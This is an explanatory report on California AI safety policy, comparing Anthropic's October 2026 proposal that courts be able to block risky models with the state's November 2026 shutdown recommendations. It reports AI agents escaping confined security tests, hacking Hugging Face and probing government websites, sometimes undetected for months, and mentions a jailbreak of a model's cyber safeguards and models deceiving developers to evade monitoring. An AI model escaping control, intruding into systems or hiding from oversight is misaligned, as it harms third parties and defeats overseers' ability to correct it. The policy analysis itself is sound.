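# Reactions to Anthropic's October 2026 proposal that courts be able to block risky AI models in California

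## Why was California asking for advice on AI safety law?

California is home to 32 of the world's 50 top private AI companies, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). With no federal safety rules for them in place, it has written its own. In September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems, Governor Gavin Newsom gave a state agency two months to recommend how to strengthen those rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote to Newsom on 15 October, while the agency was still at work, proposing that government be able to ask a court to block an AI model that poses a serious risk. Newsom was due to leave office in early January 2027, about seven weeks after the agency's deadline.

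California had already debated two bills to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both houses of the Legislature at the end of August 2024. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" before it began training. This meant stopping the training, the model, and every derivative of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people controlled. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions under which it would shut a model down, and to consider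 whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Beyond its shutdown provisions, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

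The bill would have let the attorney general act before anyone was harmed. A violation could have led to a fine if it caused injury, damage or theft, or if it posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For any violation of the bill, the attorney general could also have asked a judge for an injunction, a binding order to do something or to stop doing it.

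Wiener had narrowed these powers in August 2024. His amendments removed full shutdown and deletion from the remedies that the bill named. According to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, the attorney general could also no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, a change that Anthropic had suggested. This overstates the change, since the final text kept both injunctions and fines for imminent threats. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a backer of the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary".

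In a letter that August, Anthropic (2024) listed among its concerns that the attorney general could still enforce the whole bill by injunction, "including before any harm has occurred". It accepted that this power was much narrower than in the earlier version but called it "a vector for overreach". Two years later, Anthropic itself proposed that courts be able to block risky AI models.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. The message contains no objection to the shutdown capability or the attorney general's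 powers. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it was based on evidence.

Newsom turned to outside experts to gather that evidence, as he would again in 2026. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Governor of California, 2024) named the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its report in June 2025, and SB 53 built on it.

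### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in 2026. It kept a threshold of 10^26 operations, despite Newsom's earlier doubts about regulating by size. Its heaviest duties, most of which concern disclosure, fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, deals with the risks it finds, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. Each developer writes its own framework and chooses its own risk thresholds, but it must comply with the framework it publishes. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent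 of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it is using internally.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

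Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act also bars developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting concerns about a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

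Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest company subject to these penalties, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The act gives the attorney general no express power to seek a court order to stop a dangerous model. Injunctions appear in the act only as a remedy for whistleblowers.

The definition of a critical safety incident proved important in 2026. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured. But this category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and it applies only where the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent could therefore escape from its developer's test and break into another company's computers without the developer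 having a clear duty to report it.

### The incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that works through a task using software tools, and often the internet, without a person approving each step. Developers test agents' hacking skills in closed environments, and in 2026 several agents got out.

In the best-known case, in July, an agent running on some of OpenAI's most advanced models left its confined environment during a security test and reached the open internet. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the agent then attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts open-source models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agent had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure the week before, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026).

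In early September, Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model had reached real outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The day before the disclosure, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down improvements to its models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day.

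By the end of the month OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites. On 25 September it paused training of its most capable models.

Most public information about these events comes from the companies. They described the incidents as computer intrusions and reported no injuries. As described, the incidents would fall outside SB 53's loss-of-control category. Newsom's order of 18 September referred to agents that had in some instances gone undetected for months, and to apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products.

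Federal law did not supply the missing safety rules. Lau and colleagues reported that President Donald Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it was voluntary.

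### Two laws on outside evaluators

California took its first legislative step that autumn on 9 September, when Newsom signed two bills concerning the people who check developers' work. The Legislature had been working on both since before the summer's incidents.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate the IVOs and must also convene working groups on standards. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature. The official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists duties for the agency and for IVOs but none for developers, so working with an IVO appears to be voluntary for them. An early draft gave developers an incentive to take part. If someone sued over injury or damage from a certified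 model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Legislators dropped that provision.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These auditors assess whether a model complies with state law, while the IVOs covered by the other law assess how risky it is.

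### The September executive order

Newsom signed his executive order nine days later. Part of it speeds up work on the two new laws. SB 813 had given the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the IVO system, and the order requires the agency to post its application rules and criteria by 1 May 2027. The agency must begin carrying out AB 1405 by 1 December 2027.

The rest of the order asked for advice. Working with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts, the agency had until 16 November 2026 to report on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changes to state law, including at least these four:

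- requiring every large frontier developer to have a designated IVO on site, carrying out periodic audits and evaluations
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file, to standards that an IVO considers adequate
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking on an ongoing basis that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, among them the recently reported ones

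The last item directly addresses the gap in SB 53's definition. The other three depend on IVOs, none of which existed yet. Even on the faster timetable, organisations would not know the designation criteria until the following spring.

The State of California's order did not define "kill switch", which can mean either a developer's technical ability to shut down its own model or a government's power to make the developer do so. The accompanying press release, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), suggests the technical meaning, since it describes an "emergency shutoff" that companies would develop. SB 1047 would have required much the same thing, and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the order as a change in Newsom's position on measures he had once vetoed.

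None of the four questions concerns who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, or whether a judge has to agree. A shutdown mechanism is of limited use if the developer alone decides when to use it. The list also omitted the most contentious part of SB 1047's enforcement, the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm occurred. The words "at least" left the agency free to consider other questions, and Anthropic's October letter and the agency's November report both later addressed who decides.

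The order imposed no new obligations on AI companies. Those would require legislation, and the day before he signed the order, Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session. Kuang pointed out that the November deadline meant the recommendations could form the basis for such a session.

On 23 September, Newsom named four experts to advise on the work (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, had been the first White House chief digital officer and sat on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, had been acting director of the White House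 Office of Science and Technology Policy. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of frontier technology, had advised the federal US AI Safety Institute.

Of the four, only Goldman mentioned shutdown in the statements published that day, calling "whether a model can be reliably shut down" one of the hardest questions in the field. The experts' role was to advise the agency, which was to make the recommendations. The new group had 54 days, compared with the nine months or so that Li, Cuéllar and Chayes had spent on their report.

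## What did Anthropic propose, and how would a court order work?

Anthropic's letter to Newsom was dated 15 October 2026, a month before the Government Operations Agency's recommendations were due. Anthropic was responding to the September executive order, but its central proposal was about who may stop a dangerous model, a question the order had not listed. Anthropic wrote that the government "should be able to ask a court to block" any model in which a review had found a serious risk.

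The letter's full text does not appear to be public. Politico first reported its contents on 27 October, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the letter was genuine. Reuters (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models*) and The Next Web (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*) later covered it too. The Next Web relies on Politico for how the mechanism would work. Both articles quote only a few phrases from the letter, so most of the proposal is publicly known through reporters' paraphrases.

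### From an evaluator's warning to a court order

Under the process Stanciuc describes, an independent evaluator would test a developer's models and report any risk it found to California's attorney general. If the attorney general judged that a model posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, they could ask a court to pause it. A judge would then decide whether to issue a court order, which could stop the developer from releasing the model, using it inside the company, or working on it further.

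Rozen mentions only orders against release. The wider version matters because a developer can run a model for months before releasing it, and the model can do damage during that time. OpenAI's agent was taking part in an internal security test when it attacked Hugging Face in July. A court that could only block releases would have no power over a model at that stage.

That incident also shows how hard it could be for the attorney general to get an order. OpenAI reported no injuries, so the attorney general would have had to argue that a computer intrusion showed a risk of catastrophe, and would have needed evidence of what else the model could do and how soon. Most of that evidence would have to come from the evaluator, since the attorney general's office does not test models.

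The Legislature would have to create this power, which SB 53 does not expressly give the attorney general. It would also have to define what the developer would be doing wrong, since California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts. SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models. SB 53 contains no such ban, so a developer can publish a safety framework, follow it and still release a dangerous model without breaking the law. A bill based on the October letter would need either to prohibit creating the risk or to specify when judges may order a pause. Neither press account specifies which approach Anthropic had in mind.

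### What the published accounts leave open

The press accounts give no standard of proof, no deadline for the court, no maximum length for an order and no procedure for appeal. Anthropic's previous proposals offer some clues, since Rozen writes that the letter echoed them. The most detailed is the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. It lists several ways for a government to block unsafe models and several safeguards against abuse of that power. Anthropic wrote it mainly for the federal government and invited policymakers to mix the options, so the October letter may not have asked California for all of them.

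| Question | October letter, as reported | June framework |
|---|---|---|
| How great must the risk be? | A "serious risk"; for the attorney general to act, a near-term risk of catastrophic harm | A significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the developer's safeguards working |
| What standard of proof applies? | No detail | No detail |
| Could officials act on their own assessment of the risk? | No detail; the process starts with an evaluator's report | No, under one optional safeguard |
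| How quickly would a court rule? | No detail | Fast-tracked lawsuits are an option for imminent risks |
| Could a block start before a ruling? | No detail | Yes, as an option for imminent risks; it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it |
| How long would a block last? | No detail | A ban on deploying further models would last until the developer corrected the violation |
| Could the developer challenge it? | No detail | Yes, through expedited judicial review |

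The proposal does not set a standard of proof, and that could decide most cases. A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely true than false. Suppose the evidence shows that a model has a one-in-ten chance of killing thousands of people. A court would not block the model if the law required proof that it will cause a catastrophe. The same evidence could be enough if the law required proof only of the risk and treated one in ten as too high. The words "serious risk" do not specify what must be proved, and evaluators may be unable to put a reliable number on such a risk.

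If a block has to wait for a judge, the developer can keep running the model during the case. The framework's optional provisional block would stop the model first, then lapse if the government could not persuade a court in time. In September, according to Rozen, US senators from both parties were debating another arrangement, in which the federal government could block certain unsafe models and companies could then challenge the decision in federal court. That would leave it to the company to sue, whereas Anthropic's letter would require the government to.

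The framework's limit on officials' own judgement also has a drawback. An agency could act only if the developer had committed a specific violation, or if the developer or the evaluator had found that the model poses a significant catastrophic risk. The violations are failing to publish a required report, using an evaluator that was unqualified or had a stake in the result, and denying the evaluator enough time or access. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but it would also stop them from acting on a danger that the government knew about from other sources if both the developer and the evaluator had missed it.

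The October letter goes further than the June framework in one respect, because it would allow a court to order a developer to stop building a model. The framework's remedies include fines, bans on deploying new models and, in extreme cases, limits on the use of existing ones, but none of them would stop a developer from continuing to build a model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic also wants outside safety auditors to work inside leading AI companies. These auditors would resemble the on-site independent verification organizations (IVOs) in Newsom's order, but it is unclear from either press account whether they would be IVOs. If they had to be, the court process could not start soon, because the state had not yet designated any IVOs.

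Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly. This is meant to prevent a conflict of interest familiar from financial auditing, in which a firm that depends on its client's fees has a reason to be lenient. The June framework describes a related danger, "evaluator shopping", where companies look for the least demanding evaluator. The fund alone would not prevent this. To address it, the framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and, particularly in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Press accounts of the October letter do not specify who would match auditors to companies, or how much each company would pay.

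An evaluator who works inside a company also depends on it for information. The framework would entitle evaluators to unredacted risk reports, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. They would have to protect trade secrets and national security information but could otherwise publish their concerns, including complaints about how the developer treated them. The framework also raises the possibility of a waiting period before evaluators could take certain jobs, which would make it harder for a developer to reward a friendly evaluator.

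In June, Anthropic had asked only that developers regularly engage at least one outside evaluator, starting within six months of a law's enactment. It conceded that a mature system of independent evaluation did not yet exist. Placing permanent auditors inside every leading company would require many more qualified people than the June proposal, and the evaluator's report is the first step towards a court order.

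The letter's other main proposal is that large developers publish risk reports at least every six months. SB 53 ties public reports to new models, so a six-monthly report would give the public an account even when a developer had released nothing new. The June framework describes what such a report should contain:

- what the developer's models can do in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three
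- the ways in which the developer thinks its models could cause a catastrophe, and its defences against each
- the risk that remains after those defences, including risk from models that only the company's staff can use

An outside evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the report's main claims. The "review" in the letter's central sentence may be this kind of review, though the press accounts do not say so.

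Anthropic's June position on incident reporting was close to existing law. Its framework defined a critical safety incident much as SB 53 does, and likewise left out a loss of control that injures no one. In his order, Newsom asked whether to include such cases, and neither account of the October letter gives Anthropic's view on that question.

### The argument about kill switches

Anthropic's letter also addressed the order's question about a "kill switch", meaning a developer's technical ability to turn off an entire model. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic agreed that all the leading developers need a fast way to turn off their models, but objected to a law that required nothing more. In a phrase quoted by Rozen, it warned that requiring kill switches could give officials a "false sense of reassurance". Newsom had similarly warned of a "false sense of security" when he vetoed SB 1047.

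Anthropic preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one misbehaving agent or cutting off one customer's access, which it argued would be more effective. Press accounts do not include its full reasoning, but one practical argument is that a developer is likely to hesitate to shut down a popular model until the evidence is overwhelming, because doing so disrupts everyone who relies on it. Disabling a single agent causes little disruption, so the developer can do it on a suspicion.

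But narrow steps work only if the developer knows where the problem is, and Newsom's order described agents that had in some instances gone undetected for months. If the fault is in the model itself, every agent that runs on it may behave the same way, so turning off one leaves the others running. A full shutdown works better in that case, but a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy that runs on someone else's computers.

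The court order would also depend on a kill switch, because ordering a company to stop running a model achieves little if the company has no reliable way to do so. In its letter, Anthropic proposed that the company decide whether to use the switch, except when catastrophe was near, in which case a judge would decide.

### How far Anthropic had moved since 2024

The proposal partly reverses Anthropic's position on SB 1047. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill in its current form. Its first objection was to "broad pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to sue a company for large penalties over inadequate safety measures before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic argued that best practices in AI safety were still a matter of research, so the state might be wrong about which measures worked. The company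 had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own safety plans and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

In the same letter, though, Anthropic accepted enforcement before harm in cases of "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety" and against companies that failed to publish or follow a safety plan or lied about one. This is close to the test that the October letter would have the attorney general apply. Even Anthropic's complaint to Newsom in August 2024, after legislators had amended the bill, was that the attorney general could use injunctions to enforce all of it. A court power reserved for near-term catastrophes would have been largely consistent with what the company had said it could accept.

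The larger change is in who judges whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. In 2024, Anthropic did not want the state to prescribe or enforce the content of a company's safety plan, and it asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. By October 2026, it wanted outside auditors inside the companies, and it wanted courts to be able to order a halt to development in response to evaluators' findings. "Near-term" may also be a looser test than "imminent", depending on how a statute defines it.

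Anthropic's earlier statements had allowed for a change of this kind. In its August 2024 letter, the company predicted that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology developed. The October 2026 letter came two years and two months after the prediction, but it is less clear whether best practices had become established by then. Anthropic's June 2026 framework described the evaluation and governance of frontier AI as a "young" discipline.

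### The federal block of June 2026

Four months before Anthropic wrote to Newsom, the US government restricted access to two of the company's models without involving a court. On 12 June, three days after the public launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

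The government did not publish the order or its reasons. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity trade site, reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule about technology that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The department regularly sends companies private letters restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this order's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national anywhere in the world.

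Anthropic and the officials who spoke to the press emphasised different things. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which relayed these remarks, said it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to crush a company the administration disliked. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain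 risk earlier in the year. Neither publication had conclusive evidence of the motive.

After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department partly lifted its restrictions, allowing Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

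Under the process in the October letter, an evaluator would have had to report the jailbreak, and the attorney general would have had to convince a judge that it pointed to a near-term catastrophe. Anthropic could presumably have presented its evidence that other models found the same flaws. The federal order skipped these steps and took effect within hours. That speed was valuable if officials were right about the danger, because the model would have stayed available to attackers during a court hearing. But if Anthropic was right that the flaw was minor, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people for little reason, without an independent body first checking its reasoning.

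In its statement on the day of the June order, Anthropic wrote that it had already publicly supported giving the government power to block unsafe models. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order did not meet that standard.

The federal process was still secret when Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary framework for developers to offer the government access to their most advanced models before release. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August without publishing it, and the Center for American Progress called it voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two days before Anthropic's letter, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…*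 that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. A California law could not have prevented the June order, because federal export controls do not depend on a state court's approval. Only Congress could require the Commerce Department to go through a judge before acting against a developer, and Anthropic was making a similar case to Congress with a draft federal bill.

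## How did Newsom's office respond?

Newsom's office does not appear to have responded publicly to Anthropic's letter. Rozen reported that the office did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on 28 October, and no later statement about the letter from Newsom or his staff has been found. The lack of a response does not show whether Newsom supported or opposed giving the decision to a judge.

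Three weeks later, though, his administration took its own position on most of the questions Anthropic had raised. On 18 November the Government Operations Agency published "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", the recommendations Newsom had ordered in September. The agency recommended letting state officials order a shutdown themselves in an emergency, whereas Anthropic wanted a judge to decide whether to stop a dangerous model.

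No public evidence shows that the letter influenced the November report. The agency had other advice to draw on, including that of its four expert advisers and a list of recommendations that OpenAI sent Newsom on 20 October. Newsom had also already asked about on-site evaluators and kill switches in his September order, so Anthropic and the agency were partly answering the same questions.

### What the agency recommended

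The November report is 85 pages long (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Newsom released it in Washington and called on Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). Some press accounts credit the expert panel with drawing up the recommendations, but according to the governor's press release, the agency developed the report in consultation with the experts and the Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Most of the recommendations would need new legislation.

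The biggest departure from SB 53 is that the agency wants the state, rather than each developer, to decide what counts as safe enough. The state would set minimum standards, and independent evaluators would test models during training, development and deployment. This goes beyond what Newsom had asked about in September, when the State of California's order referred to standards that an independent verification organization (IVO) considered adequate. State standards would prevent evaluators from choosing the standards they test against, but officials would have to write technical rules for a fast-changing field. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that the state might be wrong about which safety measures worked.

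According to the press release, these standards would apply to "all AI companies", whereas SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with high revenue. The release's list of recommendations does not specify how much a small company would have to do. Applying the standards to all companies would address Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. But it could also raise his other objection, to strict rules for even basic uses, unless the state matched the standards to the risk.

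Newsom's office collected reactions in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). The office presumably chose them because they were favourable, but several describe specific recommendations. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, wrote that heavy investment in AI research would be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The category would then include a well-funded company that had trained a powerful model but had little to sell yet.

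Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the AI safety group Secure AI Project, listed "mandatory embedded evaluators" among the recommendations. This would require developers to take part in the apparently voluntary system set up by SB 813. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI noted that the agency had left the Legislature to decide who would select and pay the evaluators. Those choices will largely determine how independent the evaluators are.

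#### Faster incident reports

Developers would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). They would still have 24 hours to report "imminent catastrophic risks". SB 53's existing 24-hour rule covers any imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so if legislators used the new phrase literally, developers could have longer than they do now to report a danger to one or two people.

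A shorter deadline helps only if the incident has to be reported. Under SB 53, a loss of control that injures no one generally does not, and Newsom had asked the agency to look at that gap. The press release promises expanded incident reporting but gives no new definition of a reportable incident. Bullock thought the reporting recommendations looked good on a quick reading but added that much would depend on the bill's wording. Faster reporting would also do little about agents that go unnoticed for months if the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, as it does under SB 53.

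#### Limits on self-improvement

The agency also went beyond the four questions in Newsom's order by recommending that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California's press release describes a "power to cap" the development and use of such systems. After a first reading, Bullock called it a ban. A ban would apply as soon as the law took effect, while a power to cap would let officials choose when to impose a limit and how strict to make it.

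Either version needs a definition that developers cannot easily avoid. If the rule covered only work with no human input, a company could escape it by having an employee approve each step without really checking it. If it covered all use of AI in designing AI, it would include ordinary coding assistance. AVERI wrote that it agreed that the first priority for IVOs should be to monitor steps towards recursive self-improvement. That monitoring could give the state some evidence on where to draw the line.

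Press accounts of the October letter mention no equivalent limit. Anthropic proposed letting a court stop a company from building a particular model after an evaluator found a serious risk. A cap would restrict a research method, whichever model a company was using, and the state could impose it before anyone had identified a dangerous model.

### From "kill switch" to "emergency brake"

In September, Newsom had asked whether the state should require a kill switch. By 1 December, he had said of such a switch, "No one can find it", at a Politico event in San Francisco, according to McCormick (2026) in *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan*. Newsom said his administration had wanted to "stress test" the idea and had instead proposed "an emergency brake that can throttle" a model and slow it down, which he contrasted with pushing "one big red button".

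Newsweek also reported that the agency had in mind several layers of intervention rather than an on-off switch, though it did not list them. A developer could, for example, limit how many copies of a model run at once, take away agents' internet access, or restrict the model to a few customers. Each would reduce the danger while leaving some uses intact.

This is close to the preference for narrower steps in Anthropic's October letter, but the two sides differed over who could require those steps. Anthropic wanted to leave the choice to the developer unless catastrophe was near. Woodside's summary of the November report includes state authority to issue emergency orders and require corrective action, so officials could apparently demand a narrower fix as well as a shutdown.

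Newsom's account in December was also milder than his office's press release, which listed "emergency shutdown authority" first among its headline points and described an order for an immediate shutdown. The two are compatible if a shutdown is the last of several steps, but a company worried about losing its product would care much more about that step than the earlier ones.

If Newsom is right that no reliable kill switch exists, a shutdown order might not work. The agency's remedy is to make developers prepare "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting their models down. The September order had suggested that an IVO verify these protocols. This could be done with a drill in which the developer must stop every running copy of a model within a set time, while the evaluator checks that no automatic process restarts one. The drill would not detect a copy outside the developer's control,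 such as one that an agent had moved to other servers unnoticed.

### Who could order a shutdown?

Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The company would therefore have the first chance to act. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026), described the state's powers more broadly, saying that officials could intervene in a company's work if they determined that its models were at risk of going rogue.

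These descriptions may refer to different steps. Officials might be able to demand a correction once they see a risk, and order a shutdown only if the company refuses. Either way, officials would decide based on their own finding. The published summaries do not define an emergency or specify how strong the evidence must be. They also do not explain what happens if a company takes steps to contain a model but officials consider them inadequate, which is probably more likely than an outright refusal.

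The press release refers only to "the state," without naming an official who would issue the order. Candidates include the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, and the Government Operations Agency, which will designate the IVOs. The governor appoints the heads of both. Anthropic's proposal would give the first decision to the attorney general, whom Californians elect separately, and the second to a judge. Letting an agency issue the order would therefore give the governor more influence over which models the state stops and make it more important for the law to require published reasons.

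No published description of the shutdown power includes a role for a judge, before or after the order. A court would probably have one anyway, because companies can ordinarily challenge a state agency's orders in court, and due process generally requires a prompt hearing after the government acts in an emergency. But the model would normally be off by the time a court heard the case. The company would have to persuade the judge to intervene, and courts often defer to agencies on technical questions.

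Newsom was promoting a plan that would apparently let officials order a shutdown without going to court. That goes further than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, which would have required the attorney general to ask a judge for an injunction. His support for a shutdown order does not contradict the veto, because he did not object to the injunction power when he vetoed the bill.

In July, House lawmakers proposed a similar power in the "AI Kill Switch Act". Rozen describes the bill as letting US officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. Under the bill as described, officials would not have to wait for a company to refuse to act.

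California's attorney general can already sue an AI company after an incident. The week Newsom released the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. According to Newsweek, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by failing to set up proper safeguards and monitoring. The lawsuit came about four months after the attack, and both Anthropic and the agency were looking for a way to stop a model much sooner.

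### The two proposals compared

The table compares the October letter with the November report, based on press accounts of the letter and published descriptions of the report. A bill could settle many of the unresolved questions.

| Question | October letter | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A judge, at the attorney general's request | State officials; the governor's press release names no office |
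| What is the trigger? | An evaluator reports a risk, and the attorney general judges that it could soon lead to catastrophe | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, as Johnson describes it |
| What can the state stop? | A model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it | A model's operation; under a separate power, recursive self-improvement |
| Are there milder steps? | Anthropic prefers them, but press accounts do not specify whether a court could order them | Yes, including throttling and corrective action |
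| When does a court take part? | Before the order takes effect | No role described; a company could probably sue afterwards |
| Who pays evaluators? | Developers, through a state-run fund | Left to the Legislature |
| Who picks evaluators? | No detail | Left to the Legislature |

The main argument for a court order is that someone outside the government tests the evidence before a company loses the use of its model. The developer can question the evaluator's methods, and the judge has no product to protect or political stake in looking tough on AI companies. But judges are not experts in AI and would depend on competing specialists, some of whom work for the developer.

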